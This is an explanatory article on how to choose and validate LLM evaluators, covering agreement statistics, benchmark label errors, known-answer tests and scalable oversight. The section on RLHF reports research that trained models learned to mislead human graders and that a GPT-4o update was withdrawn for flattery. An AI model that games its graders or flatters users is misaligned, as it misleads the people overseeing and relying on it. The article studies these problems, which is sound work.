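# Choosing reliable LLM evaluators when they are more capable than human graders

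## What LLM evaluators do and what it means to trust one

An LLM evaluator, also called a judge or an autograder, is a large language model that grades text. It receives grading instructions and a piece of work, usually another language model's output, and returns a score, a ranking, or a pass or fail. Developers turned to evaluators largely because human graders (people, expert or not, whose scores serve as labels) are slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, estimated that their best evaluator took over a thousand times less time and money than the non-experts they recruited for the same grading.

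On some tasks, LLM evaluators now grade more accurately than the people who used to check them. This makes it harder to choose between two evaluators, because the usual method is to see which one agrees better with people.

### One grading call

Suppose a nurse-midwife asks an AI assistant when to withhold a dose of magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in pregnant women with dangerously high blood pressure. The assistant says to withhold it if the patient takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute or has lost her knee reflexes. To grade that reply, a developer gives an LLM evaluator a prompt containing an instruction to grade, a scoring scale, the question and the reply. Dev and colleagues found that this simple prompt generally did better than more elaborate ones.

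The developer may add a reference answer. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) quotes a World Health Organization guideline that could be used as one. The guideline lists three warning signs: slow breathing, absent knee reflexes, and urine output under 30 millilitres an hour over the previous four hours. The evaluator compares the reply with the list, perhaps writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict.

The form of the verdict depends on the grading format. Under pass/fail grading, with the criterion "names every warning sign", the reply fails. Under numerical scoring, it earns partial credit. Ren's measure, key-fact recall, is the share of facts on an expert's list that an answer conveys, with half credit for a partial mention. It would give this reply 2/3. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two replies, which doesn't show how good either one is. This reply would beat one that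 named only slow breathing and lose to one that named all three signs.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow a general formula for the call from an earlier survey. With $J$ for the evaluator, it reads:

$$(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)$$

Here $T$ is the format, $C$ the criteria, $X$ the work to grade and $R$ an optional reference. $Y$ is the verdict, $E$ an explanation and $F$ any feedback on how to improve the work. Changing any input can change $Y$, even when the criterion has the same name. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares three open-source tools that all measure "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer sticks to the text supplied with it. MLflow scores it from 1 to 5, Ragas gives 0 or 1, and LlamaIndex answers yes or no, and each tool uses different instructions. If the three return 3, 1 and "no" for the same answer,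 a developer has no obvious way to decide which to believe.

Large benchmarks often build a numerical score out of many pass/fail verdicts. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses as a model for its own scoring, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion $i$ carries points $p_i$, which are negative for things a reply should not do. The evaluator sets $m_i = 1$ if the reply meets the criterion and $0$ if not, and the score is

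$$\frac{\sum_i m_i p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}$$

so a reply that does enough harm can score below zero.

Developers use evaluators to score models on benchmarks, to provide training rewards, and to monitor systems after release. For example, *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses rubric grades as rewards when training health models, and a released system can block replies that an evaluator rates as unsafe. A wrong verdict on a benchmark distorts the ranking, while one in training teaches the model to repeat whatever the evaluator wrongly rewarded. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat verdicts as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb.

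### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an item, whether or not anyone knows it. An evaluator's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match ground truth:

$$A(J) = \Pr[J(x) = y^*(x)]$$

where $J(x)$ is the evaluator's verdict on item $x$ and $y^*(x)$ is the correct one. In practice people compute accuracy against trusted labels, which are verdicts from a method accurate enough to stand in for ground truth. Human grades usually play this part, though they contain errors of their own.

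In ordinary speech, a reliable evaluator is one people can trust. Some researchers use the word almost as broadly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts accuracy as one component of "reliability". In measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to measure abstract qualities, reliability means only how stable a result is when someone measures the same thing again.

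An evaluator can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. If it always prefers the first of two replies, it will repeat every verdict when run again on the same pairs in the same order, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. But if the better reply comes first in half of the pairs, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give a version of this example and found milder cases among 21 real models. They showed the models each pair in both orders, so a model with no position bias would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points from an even split and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from it, yet both had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. Four of the 21 models were within one point of even. Position bias is at least easy to detect, since a developer can swap the replies and check whether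 the verdict changes.

High consistency is harder to interpret when no such bias explains it. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed 4 of 54 models as "super-consistent" but did not determine whether they were more reliable than the rest or were oversimplifying difficult judgments.

An evaluator is valid if its verdicts measure the quality that people want measured. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a clear failure of validity in a study of AI agents working in teams. The study was meant to count the falsehoods that agents asserted, but its evaluator's job was to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the evaluator counted the report as a hallucination. Labels from three capable evaluators reproduced the problem under the same scoring, so a better model would not have fixed it.

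The two properties correspond to two kinds of error. Random error makes verdicts vary from run to run, so repeating the evaluation reveals it. Systematic error, such as favouring the first reply or the evaluator's own outputs, stays the same across runs.

### Whether research has neglected validity

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted evaluators before establishing that they measure the right thing. They say most scrutiny has gone to reliability, meaning whether verdicts stay the same after a rerun, a reordering or a change of wording. The main evidence for validity has been correlation with human scores, which depends on the quality of those scores. For example, many papers validate evaluators against SummEval, a set of human-graded summaries. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three of these papers defined "fluency" for the evaluator. Only one used the original human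 graders' definition, and it added a confused reference to "disfluency", a speech disorder. The human graders had also compared five summaries side by side, while the evaluators scored them singly or in pairs, on different scales. These differences make a high correlation between human and evaluator scores hard to interpret.

The complaint that validity is neglected depends partly on how studies are classified. Under the definitions the paper adopts, systematic error is a validity problem, yet it counts the many studies of position bias, a systematic error, as work on reliability. Validity looks less neglected if those studies are counted there instead. A narrower complaint remains, that researchers have mostly tested whether verdicts stay the same when they should and seldom whether they change when they should.

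*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both the steadiness and the responsiveness of evaluators. Seven evaluators judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then judged the claims again after small edits. Some edits changed only the style or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim overreach, for instance by deleting a "may", so the verdict should have changed. Three human annotators decided which kind each edit was. The evaluators kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

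Their figure for responsiveness depends on how they measured it. The researchers collected graded scores, chose the cut-off themselves and compared evaluators at a high level of steadiness. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the real changes but raised more false alarms. They also studied only one quality, overclaiming. Still, the gap is large enough to support the narrower criticism, and rerunning the evaluators would not have revealed it, however many times it was done.

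Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, similarly observe that researchers rarely examine evaluators' judgments beyond comparing them with human labels. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, followed up the original argument with 45 questions for anyone building an evaluator, including what the criteria miss and what harm a wrong result could do.

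### Choosing between evaluators that disagree

Ren needed an evaluator for an assistant that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, and tested five candidates on 6,853 items that physicians had labelled. Each item pairs a reply with one criterion, and the evaluator decides whether the reply meets it. The table shows how often each candidate agreed with the physicians, in percent. The last column covers only the items where the physicians agreed with each other.

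| Evaluator | Where physicians said "met" | Where physicians said "not met" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3 | 44.6 | 88.7 |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9 | 55.3 | 87.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| gpt-5-mini | 80.7 | 69.5 | 79.1 |
| gpt-5 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| Always answers "met" | 100 | 0 | 85.2 |

Overall agreement is a poor guide here, since a rule that always answers "met" outscores three of the five models. Ren instead compared how often each evaluator said "met". Physicians did so 77% of the time. gpt-oss-120b came closest to that rate, while GPT-5 was nearly 19 points below it, which Ren read as poor calibration. That may be right, but GPT-5 would produce the same numbers if it were catching faults that the physicians had missed, and these labels alone can't show which explanation is correct.

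The difficulty is easy to state exactly. Suppose two evaluators give pass/fail verdicts and disagree on a share $d$ of the items. On each of those items exactly one of them is right. If evaluator 1 is right on a share $q$ of them, then

$$A_1 - A_2 = d(2q - 1)$$

We can measure $d$ by running both evaluators, but measuring $q$ requires ground truth or something close to it. If two evaluators disagree on 10% of items, they could be equally accurate, or either one could be more accurate by as much as ten percentage points.

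Sometimes there are no labels to check an evaluator against. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five evaluators grade an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and one reported hallucinations that none of the other four did. Without expert grades, it was unclear whether that evaluator was faulty or the other four had missed something. Because evaluators that agree may share a bias, the researchers present their procedure as a way to narrow down the candidate evaluators before experts check them.

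How serious the problem is depends on the capability gap, the difference in skill at a task between two parties, such as an evaluator and the person checking it. If the evaluator outperforms only non-experts, experts can still judge whether it is reliable. Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with three administrative assistants on school essays that experts had scored. The assistants' scores differed from the experts' by an average of about 16 percentage points of the scale, and the model's average difference was 3 points smaller. On biology questions, with three other non-experts, the model's advantage was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. This was a small pilot, but anyone with access to the expert scores could rank more evaluators the same way.

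Deciding whether to trust an evaluator is harder when it seems to outperform the experts. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the model Gemma-4-31B matched physicians' labels on HealthBench criteria slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 against 0.672 on macro F1, a score that weights "met" and "not met" labels equally). This shows that the model predicts physicians' labels well, but not that it is right more often than a physician. On mathematical proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that a panel of evaluators and a human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 items. A stronger model regraded 40 of these and agreed with the human only slightly more often than with the panel, so the regrading did little to show which was right more often.

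Experts can sometimes recognise good grading that they would not have produced. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating criticisms of 82 papers. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but it also raised more incorrect points.

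Finally, some work would take any person too long to check, even if they have the skill. Huyen points out that a grader may have to read a whole book to verify a summary of it. Half of the papers that Kim and colleagues studied came with 18 or fewer code files, but one came with 8,285. A single benchmark can contain items of all these kinds, so an evaluator that experts have found reliable on some items may be unchecked on the rest.

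### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight covers methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Choosing an evaluator that grades better than the people checking it is one instance of this problem.

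Scalable oversight methods are hard to test because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the tasks that need them are by definition ones on which people struggle to evaluate performance. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians check the advice at the end.

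Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read, and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. These results come from eight people, after the researchers dropped one participant from each group of five for doing too well unaided. Someone who already outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert.

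Sandwiching needs an answer key or experts who are more capable than the model. It can show that a method works when someone can measure the capability gap between the graders and the model, but people have to assume that the method also works where the gap can't be measured.

Testers judge an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with something else, by default an unaided human grader's scores. They can instead use items whose correct answers are already known, or give the evaluator a text that contains everything needed for the verdict and check the verdict against that text. Without an answer key, they can look for contradictions among the evaluator's own verdicts, or compare them with other evaluators' verdicts, either to estimate how accurate each evaluator is or to reward those whose reports help predict the others'. They can also compare the verdicts with the grades of people who have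 AI assistance, for example people who listen to two models debate. Finally, they can pay for a small set of trusted labels and use it to audit a much larger number of verdicts.

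## Why agreement with human graders stops working as the yardstick

Developers who choose evaluators by their agreement with human graders usually measure that agreement on a sample of outputs that both have graded. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, is a typical example. One expert labelled 320 responses using the same instructions as the evaluator, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the earlier labels. The evaluator agreed with the first expert about as well as the two experts agreed with each other.

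### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can look high by chance, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of "yes" and "no" verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the chatbot study, kappa on one of the main labels was 0.52 between the evaluator and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts.

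*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, reports enough detail for a worked example. The table shows, in percent, how an evaluator and human raters graded the same answers.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Evaluator: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The evaluator and the human graders agree on 88.3% of answers. The evaluator accepts 62.1% and the humans accept 72.0%, so the agreement expected by chance is $P_e = 0.621 \times 0.720 + 0.379 \times 0.280 = 0.553$, and kappa is about 0.74. On a common scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement.

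Kappa doesn't show whether the human graders or the evaluator are wrong when they disagree. In most of the disagreements here, the graders accepted an answer that the evaluator rejected. *Beyond Case Law* attributes these to the evaluator being too strict about answers that are accurate but underspecified. That is plausible, because the graders had official answers to check against.

*Judge's Verdict* had 54 models score answers against a reference and ranked them by how well their scores correlated with those of human annotators. Llama 3 70B came first, at 0.880, and the much newer GPT-5-chat came 33rd, at 0.809. The newer model may be worse at this task, but a ranking by agreement with humans can't establish that on its own.

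### How shared mistakes raise agreement

Suppose an evaluator gives yes/no verdicts with accuracy $a$, the human grader has accuracy $h$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\Pr[\text{agree}] = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

Annotators for *Judge's Verdict* had to reach an accuracy of $h = 0.8$ in a pilot before starting the main work. If the human grader is that accurate, a perfect evaluator agrees with the human 80% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy agrees 74% of the time. The better evaluator still scores higher, but a ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a six-point gap in agreement. In general, the gap in agreement is the gap in accuracy multiplied by $2h - 1$. At $h = 0.55$ the ten-point gap would shrink to one point, and if $h$ is below 0.5, the more accurate evaluator agrees with the human less often.

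A worse problem arises when the errors aren't independent. Let $s$ be the share of items that the evaluator and the human both get wrong. Then

$$\Pr[\text{agree}] = a + h - 1 + 2s$$

With the other terms fixed, raising an evaluator's accuracy by one percentage point raises agreement by one point, while raising the rate of shared mistakes by one point raises agreement by two. The table compares four hypothetical evaluators with a human grader who is 80% accurate. The kappa values assume that half the correct verdicts are "yes" and that errors are split equally between "yes" and "no".

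| Evaluator | Accuracy | Mistakes shared with the human | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Errors independent of the human's | 90% | 2% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Over half its errors shared | 82% | 10% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Copies every human verdict | 80% | 20% | 100% | 1.00 |

A developer who picks the evaluator with the highest agreement gets the copier, the least accurate of the four. The perfect evaluator ranks third on agreement, and using kappa doesn't change the order.

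Training a model on human ratings pushes it toward copying human graders, even when nobody intends it. People and models can also be swayed by the same surface features. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that models favor longer answers, probably because training on human feedback often rewarded length.

Hiring more graders helps only with independent mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three miss the same subtle fault, the majority misses it too.

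### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no standard for how much agreement is enough. They ask instead whether the evaluator would serve as well as another human from the same pool. For categorical labels, the test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
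2. The tester leaves out one person, $j$. For each item, the tester computes the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the evaluator, and the share who gave the same label as $j$.
3. The tester then computes $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the evaluator matches the others at least as well as $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count towards both.
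4. A t-test checks whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the evaluator is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The tester repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

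On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. The score used to compare evaluators is the average of $\rho_j^f$ over all the people.

Passing shows that the evaluator predicts the group's labels about as well as a typical member does, minus the allowance, but not that those labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, an evaluator that always predicts the majority vote gets the highest possible average, 1. With three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time, a perfect evaluator would score 0.992, slightly less than an evaluator that copies the majority and is wrong on about a tenth of the items.

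That difference is negligible, so the test works well when people's mistakes are independent. But if the annotators all made the same mistake on 15% of items and no other mistakes, a perfect evaluator would score 0.85 and fail the test with the allowance for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues also warn that an evaluator can pass because the annotators are weak. They recommend that anyone trying to show that a model outperforms people use gold labels (carefully established correct answers) and set the allowance to zero.

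A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the evaluator's, and measures how well the three agree before and after. The evaluator passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably less than 10%. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs.

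One of the datasets, a set of small images, came with gold labels, and the average human labelled 94% of the images correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect errors that the model and the humans share.

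### How accurate the human labels are

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling mistakes in four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with a source. They had an ensemble of four models relabel 160 examples from each dataset. Where the ensemble disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer. In one example, "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled inconsistent with a passage calling Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016.

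| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the ensemble was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The error rates are substantial and may be underestimates, since the researchers didn't recheck labels that the ensemble agreed with. Correcting the labels raised the measured performance of models by up to 15%. Still, in three of the four datasets, the original label was right more often than the ensemble when they disagreed. When the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, however, more than two-thirds of the labels it disagreed with were wrong. The ensemble also consisted of older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, so current evaluators would probably be right more often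 when they disagree with a label.

A developer who looks only at agreement can also underrate a model that is about as good as the human graders. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models and people mark the exact stretches of text that contained translation errors, factual errors or propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the people but made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers.

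Dev and colleagues found that their evaluators sometimes outperformed non-expert graders, and they recommend using evaluators to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. If a developer validated the same evaluators against non-experts instead of experts, every item that an evaluator graded better than the non-experts did would count as an evaluator error.

Models are not always better graders than people. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of labelling evaluative language in linguistics, found that models did not necessarily resolve the difficulties that human annotators had. It recommends checking for each new task whether a model outperforms trained non-experts. In Omar and colleagues' loneliness dataset, human labels agreed almost perfectly (0.90 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa). Substituting a model's labels lowered agreement to 0.61 at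 best. When people agree that closely and every model disagrees with them, the models are more likely to be wrong, though the people could share a mistake.

Experts make better yardsticks than crowd workers, but *Thomson* (2026), which describes a workflow for collecting expert labels, warns that inconsistent expert labels make validation unreliable no matter how good the evaluator is. Statistical methods can correct an evaluator's scores using a small set of careful labels, but any errors in those labels carry over into the corrected scores.

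### When training teaches models to convince graders

Human graders may also become less accurate as the model they grade gets better at winning approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model that imitates their ratings, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade answers from models before and after RLHF. The graders had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each program.

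After training, graders' approval of the model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. In one setting, graders misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which puts $h$ at about 0.42. If errors are independent, the more accurate of two evaluators would agree with people less at that value of $h$.

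*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll casts doubt on these results. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

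Other evidence suggests that people may approve of answers for reasons other than accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was too flattering. Both cases show that an evaluator could gain agreement with human graders by rewarding flattery, though neither shows that graders get worse as training continues.

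### When human judgement defines the target

The argument so far assumes that each item has a correct verdict that people can miss. But for questions of taste and values, human judgement may be what makes a verdict correct. An evaluator can't be more accurate than readers about whether they enjoyed a story. It can only be better than a single reader at predicting what most readers will say, and in that case the ideal evaluator is one that matches the majority vote.

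User needs fall in between. People decide what they want from an assistant, but they can misjudge their own needs when they rate an answer quickly. For example, someone may rate a flattering answer highly and later regret following it. A single set of criteria can also mix questions that have a right answer with questions that depend on the reader. Graders might judge a summary on whether it contradicts its source, which source-checking benchmarks can test, and on whether it reads pleasantly, which is a matter of taste.

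When human judgment defines the target, whether an evaluator passes can depend on whose judgment is used. Omar and colleagues tested evaluators on a dataset of conversations that people of different backgrounds had rated for safety. Four models passed when the labels came from all raters. When the researchers ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters, but pooling the labels had hidden this.

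### How the question is asked

The same experts can also produce very different yardsticks depending on the grading format. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers to grade work on 30 legal tasks. The study prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of the work, so that the order of quality was known. Each lawyer scored versions against an expert-written rubric for some tasks and compared versions in pairs for others, but never did the same task both ways.

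When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, rankings from pairwise preferences had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. The difference looks much smaller in individual judgments, where the lawyers favoured the better version 66.9% of the time with preferences and 54.2% with rubrics. Preferences were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubrics.

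Part of this advantage may come from length, since the better versions were usually longer. The researchers reversed which version was longer in 300 pairs and had lawyers judge them. From these judgments, they estimated that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more edge cases. But if the lawyers were partly rewarding length for its own sake, an evaluator that did the same would agree with them more. The results also apply only to the rubrics supplied for these tasks, and a better rubric might have done better.

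The models' quality rankings appeared closer to the lawyers' under preferences than under rubrics. GPT-5.4-mini's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.242 under rubrics and 0.611 under preferences. The larger GPT-5.4 had lower correlations in both formats, at 0.200 and 0.375, so a developer who chose an evaluator by its agreement with the lawyers would pick the smaller model.

Forcing people to pick a single answer causes another problem when several answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). It differs from ordinary disagreement because one person may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible for the same comment.

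Suppose raters must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic". 40% think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% think both are. If the last group splits evenly, 55% of raters choose "toxic". If that whole group chooses "not toxic", 60% of raters choose "not toxic". The raters' opinions are identical in both cases, but an evaluator that labels the comment "toxic" agrees with the majority only in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can recover the underlying opinions from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to choose when both labels seem reasonable.

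Requiring raters to choose one answer when they consider several reasonable can change which evaluator a developer selects. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh against forced-choice labels. When the researchers counted every answer that raters considered reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

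They argue that raters should mark every answer they find reasonable, or have a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it. Whoever uses the evaluator can then decide how to treat ambiguous cases. A content moderator, for example, might remove any comment that could reasonably be read as toxic.

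## Tests whose answers are already known

A tester can avoid depending on human graders by running a known-answer test, which uses items whose correct verdicts the tester already has. The tester hides these verdicts from the evaluator and counts how many it gets right. Nobody has to be skilled enough to judge the work, because the correct verdict comes from another source, such as a program that checks the work, a flaw that the tester planted, an answer that an expert wrote beforehand, or an event that settles the question later.

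If an evaluator gets a share $A$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

With 350 items and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.3 percentage points either way.

### Work that a program can check

A program can compare a final number with an answer key, or run code against unit tests, which give the code chosen inputs and check its outputs. To test an evaluator, the tester shows it the question and the proposed solution, then compares its verdict with the program's.

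Formal proofs allow the strictest check of this kind. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and software confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had to read those lines to reach the verdict, but people did have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis.

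A failed check means less than a passed one, because a sound idea can fail when its author can't express it in Lean. On *FormalProofBench* (2026), which scores models on graduate-level proofs by formal verification, the best model scored 33.5% in March. That score is out of date, and it measured skill at writing Lean as well as mathematics. So if a tester used formal checking to label ordinary written proofs, only the "verified" labels could be trusted.

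Simpler checks can accept bad work or reject good work. Unit tests pass code that breaks on untested inputs. A program that matches final answers will reject a right answer in an unexpected format and accept a right number that came from bad reasoning.

### JudgeBench

The best-known test built from checkable tasks is JudgeBench, in which an evaluator has to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, built it as follows:

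1. They took exam questions, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems from datasets that came with a checking program.
2. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and graded them with the program.
3. They kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.
4. A second model graded the answers too, and they dropped any answer on which it disagreed with the program. These disagreements turned out to be formatting problems.

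This left 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, an evaluator can't get far by preferring one model's style.

Each evaluator sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as wrong. Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing, which is right for an evaluator that picks an answer at random and keeps that choice when the order is swapped. An evaluator that guessed separately each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 33% may therefore reflect inconsistency more than a preference for wrong answers.

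The newer scores below come from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which averages over the two orders instead. Averaging is more lenient, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

| Evaluator | JudgeBench score | Treatment of the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Must be right in both |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Must be right in both |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 80.9% | Must be right in both |
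| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | Averaged |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | Averaged |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 94.7% | Averaged |

The top two evaluators differ by about six pairs out of 350, which is within the margin of error. JudgeBench can still show that reasoning helps GPT-5.6, but it can no longer distinguish between the best evaluators.

Wrong labels make the remaining gap even harder to interpret. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them in seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, using the answers of 114 models. They modelled the probability that model $m$ agrees with the label on item $i$ as

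$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so agreement moves from $c_i$ towards $d_i$ as ability increases. A strong enough model should almost always agree with a correct label, so $d_i$ should be close to 1, but stronger models agree less with a wrong label. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged the items that fitted better with $d_i = 0$.

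Of 19,164 items, 874 were flagged, and 81% of those had a wrong label or no single best answer. In one, the reply labeled as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Strong models made the final call on which labels were bad, so the count depends on their judgments. If JudgeBench had bad items at the same rate, just under 4% of all items, a perfect evaluator might score only 96%.

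### Planted flaws

No program can check a diagnosis or a legal argument, but a tester can insert an error into a sound one and see whether the evaluator finds it. This measures how many inserted errors the evaluator catches. It measures false alarms only if the original had no errors, because anything else the evaluator flags could be a real flaw that everyone had missed.

Planted flaws can also be used to estimate how many natural ones remain. If an evaluator finds $p$ of $P$ planted flaws, along with $n$ natural flaws that experts confirm, the estimated total of natural flaws is

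$$\hat{N} = n \cdot \frac{P}{p}$$

An evaluator that found 40 of 50 planted flaws and 20 natural ones probably missed about 5 natural flaws. This estimate assumes natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are subtler, the evaluator missed more.

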